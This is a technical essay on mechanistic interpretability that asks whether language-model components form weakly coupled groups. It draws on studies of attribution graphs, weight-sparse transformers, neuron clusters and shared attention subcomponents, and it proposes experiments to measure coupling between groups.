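Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between subcomponents, but do not consider them full explanations. Unlike an attribution graph, a computational graph contains the functions that compute later values from earlier ones, so one can run it to get the model's output.

Two simple functions show what is missing:

*b* = *a*₁*a*₂ and *b* = ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

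At *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1, the product and the ReLU both give *b* = 1, and each has a derivative of 1 with respect to both inputs. An attribution graph based on activation times derivative would therefore be identical for the two functions. But at *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = 0, the product gives 0 and the ReLU gives 1.

Ando and Simon's matrix Q is a computational graph in this sense because it is all one needs to run the system. That is why their theorems can bound the error of ignoring weak links. An attribution graph can suggest groups, but bounding their coupling also requires the functions. The researchers add that gradients tend to understate influence through an attention head that already puts nearly all its attention on one position, which could make two groups look more separate than they are.

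Their attributions do come close to the unit-free Jacobian entry proposed earlier. Each is the derivative times the source's activation, averaged over a dataset and divided by the root mean square of the target's activation. Summing the absolute values of all attributions that enter a cluster from outside would give a rough, average degree of coupling, which one could then check by intervention.

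### Models trained with few weights

Another approach is to train a new model whose weights are mostly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

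They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep and held all the others at their average over the training data. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. At equal task performance, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit but keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance.

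This test is stricter than the one Marks and colleagues used because its averages come from ordinary code rather than the task's own examples. A node that is active throughout the task but rarely elsewhere loses most of the value it has during the task when it is outside the circuit. Like the earlier test, however, this one gives each node outside the circuit only one fixed value.

The edge counts give little sign of closed groups. The two neurons and two attention channels that the quotation-mark circuit depends on have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In the circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and nodes left out of the simplified account add 1,217. The seven attention channels in the circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100.

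A limit on the number of edges does not by itself create groups. The four units in the quotation circuit have about ten edges each. If a large network had ten edges per node, placed at random, all but about 0.005% of its nodes would form a single connected piece. Some of the unused edges may be weak, or active only on other tasks, so the counts do not prove strong coupling either. Comparing the weights inside and between groups with those in a randomly rewired network would be more informative.

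The small circuits can still support accurate predictions about new inputs. The nesting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues inferred from this that an unmatched bracket in a comment should cause errors, and that a very long list should do so by diluting the signal. Both kinds of input caused errors in the complete model, and long lists also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability.

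Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one through learned translations between their activations. Changing a quotation-mark channel in the sparse model then shifted the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but not that their connections match.

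### Few active neurons

Ordinary models also use relatively few of their neurons on each token. In a large mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its small MLPs, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations and the loss rose by only 2.9%. As inneratom-ai notes, they removed none from a shared expert that is active on every token. In the Gemma 3 tests described earlier, keeping the rise in loss to the same level required 37.9% of neurons in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest. These results put a limit on how many neurons a model needs for each token, but they don't measure how strongly those neurons affect each other.

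In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) designed a five-layer model so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any token, and trained it on children's stories. For 14 of 15 prompts, they could set all but 50 or fewer neurons to zero and the predicted word still had at least 95% of its original probability. The median number of neurons needed was 12. They then trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate one of the model's sparse MLPs. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, so even clearly separated groups in the sparse version could be hard to find in the dense one.

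Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted 23 of them into six clusters, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any other cluster except "state" also changed the answer.

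The clusters therefore have recognizable roles but are not weakly coupled to each other. A chain of reasoning works because each step strongly affects the next. If weak coupling exists here, it is more likely to be between the whole chain and unrelated computations. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and a test of coupling would have to include them. The researchers say that a principled way to cluster neurons is still needed.

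Shone and Dunlap provide better evidence that groups could persist across layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A stable meaning makes it easier to assign related neurons from different layers to one group.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. These neurons could form a group with several redundant routes. If any one of three routes is enough, removing one has almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time can make strong influence look weak. A neuron with two unrelated uses, like the "John" neuron described earlier, also fits poorly into any partition by topic, even if the two uses never occur together.

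### Subcomponents that everything uses

Widely shared subcomponents cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, two subcomponents of the layer-1 attention are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. They are this common even though training penalized subcomponents for being important often. However, the decomposition of layer 1 is the least trustworthy of the four.

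If a shared subcomponent strongly affects every group, no partition makes all the groups weakly coupled. The group containing the subcomponent will strongly affect the others, even if it contains nothing else. Merging all the affected groups may leave only one group.

In the small example above, deleting K's row and column from the interaction matrix makes A and B look separate, with an interaction of only 0.05. But K still raises the input of the neurons that A and B use, and may determine whether those neurons respond at all. Removing K is therefore legitimate only if the explanation still accounts for its effect.

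This is easy if K's activation is constant, because one can add its contribution to the neurons' biases. But K's activation can vary even if K is important on every token. If it varies but the groups hardly affect it, the system is triangular in Ando and Fisher's sense, and one can study each group together with K and ignore the other groups.

Setting K aside does not work if the groups also strongly affect K. Suppose that groups influence each other directly with a strength of 0.01 per layer, while each group influences a shared subcomponent with a strength of 0.3, and that subcomponent influences every group with a strength of 0.3. After two layers, each group has affected the others with a strength of 0.09 through the shared subcomponent alone. This coupling is low-rank, so it has a compact description, but it is too strong to ignore.

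The two common attention subcomponents could be less of a problem for weak coupling. If they directed attention by position alone, they would carry information from recent tokens for every group without mixing the groups' contents. Whether they work this way depends on how much the attention pattern changes with the text.

An experiment could distinguish these cases by holding the shared subcomponents at their original values, giving everything else outside a group values from unrelated text, and measuring the change inside the group. Repeating this with the shared subcomponents free to respond would show how much influence passes through them. The number of subcomponents that must be held fixed also matters, because fixing enough of them can divide any network into groups. The division would be useful if it required fixing only 20 subcomponents out of 10,000, but fixing several thousand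 would leave most of the model unexplained.
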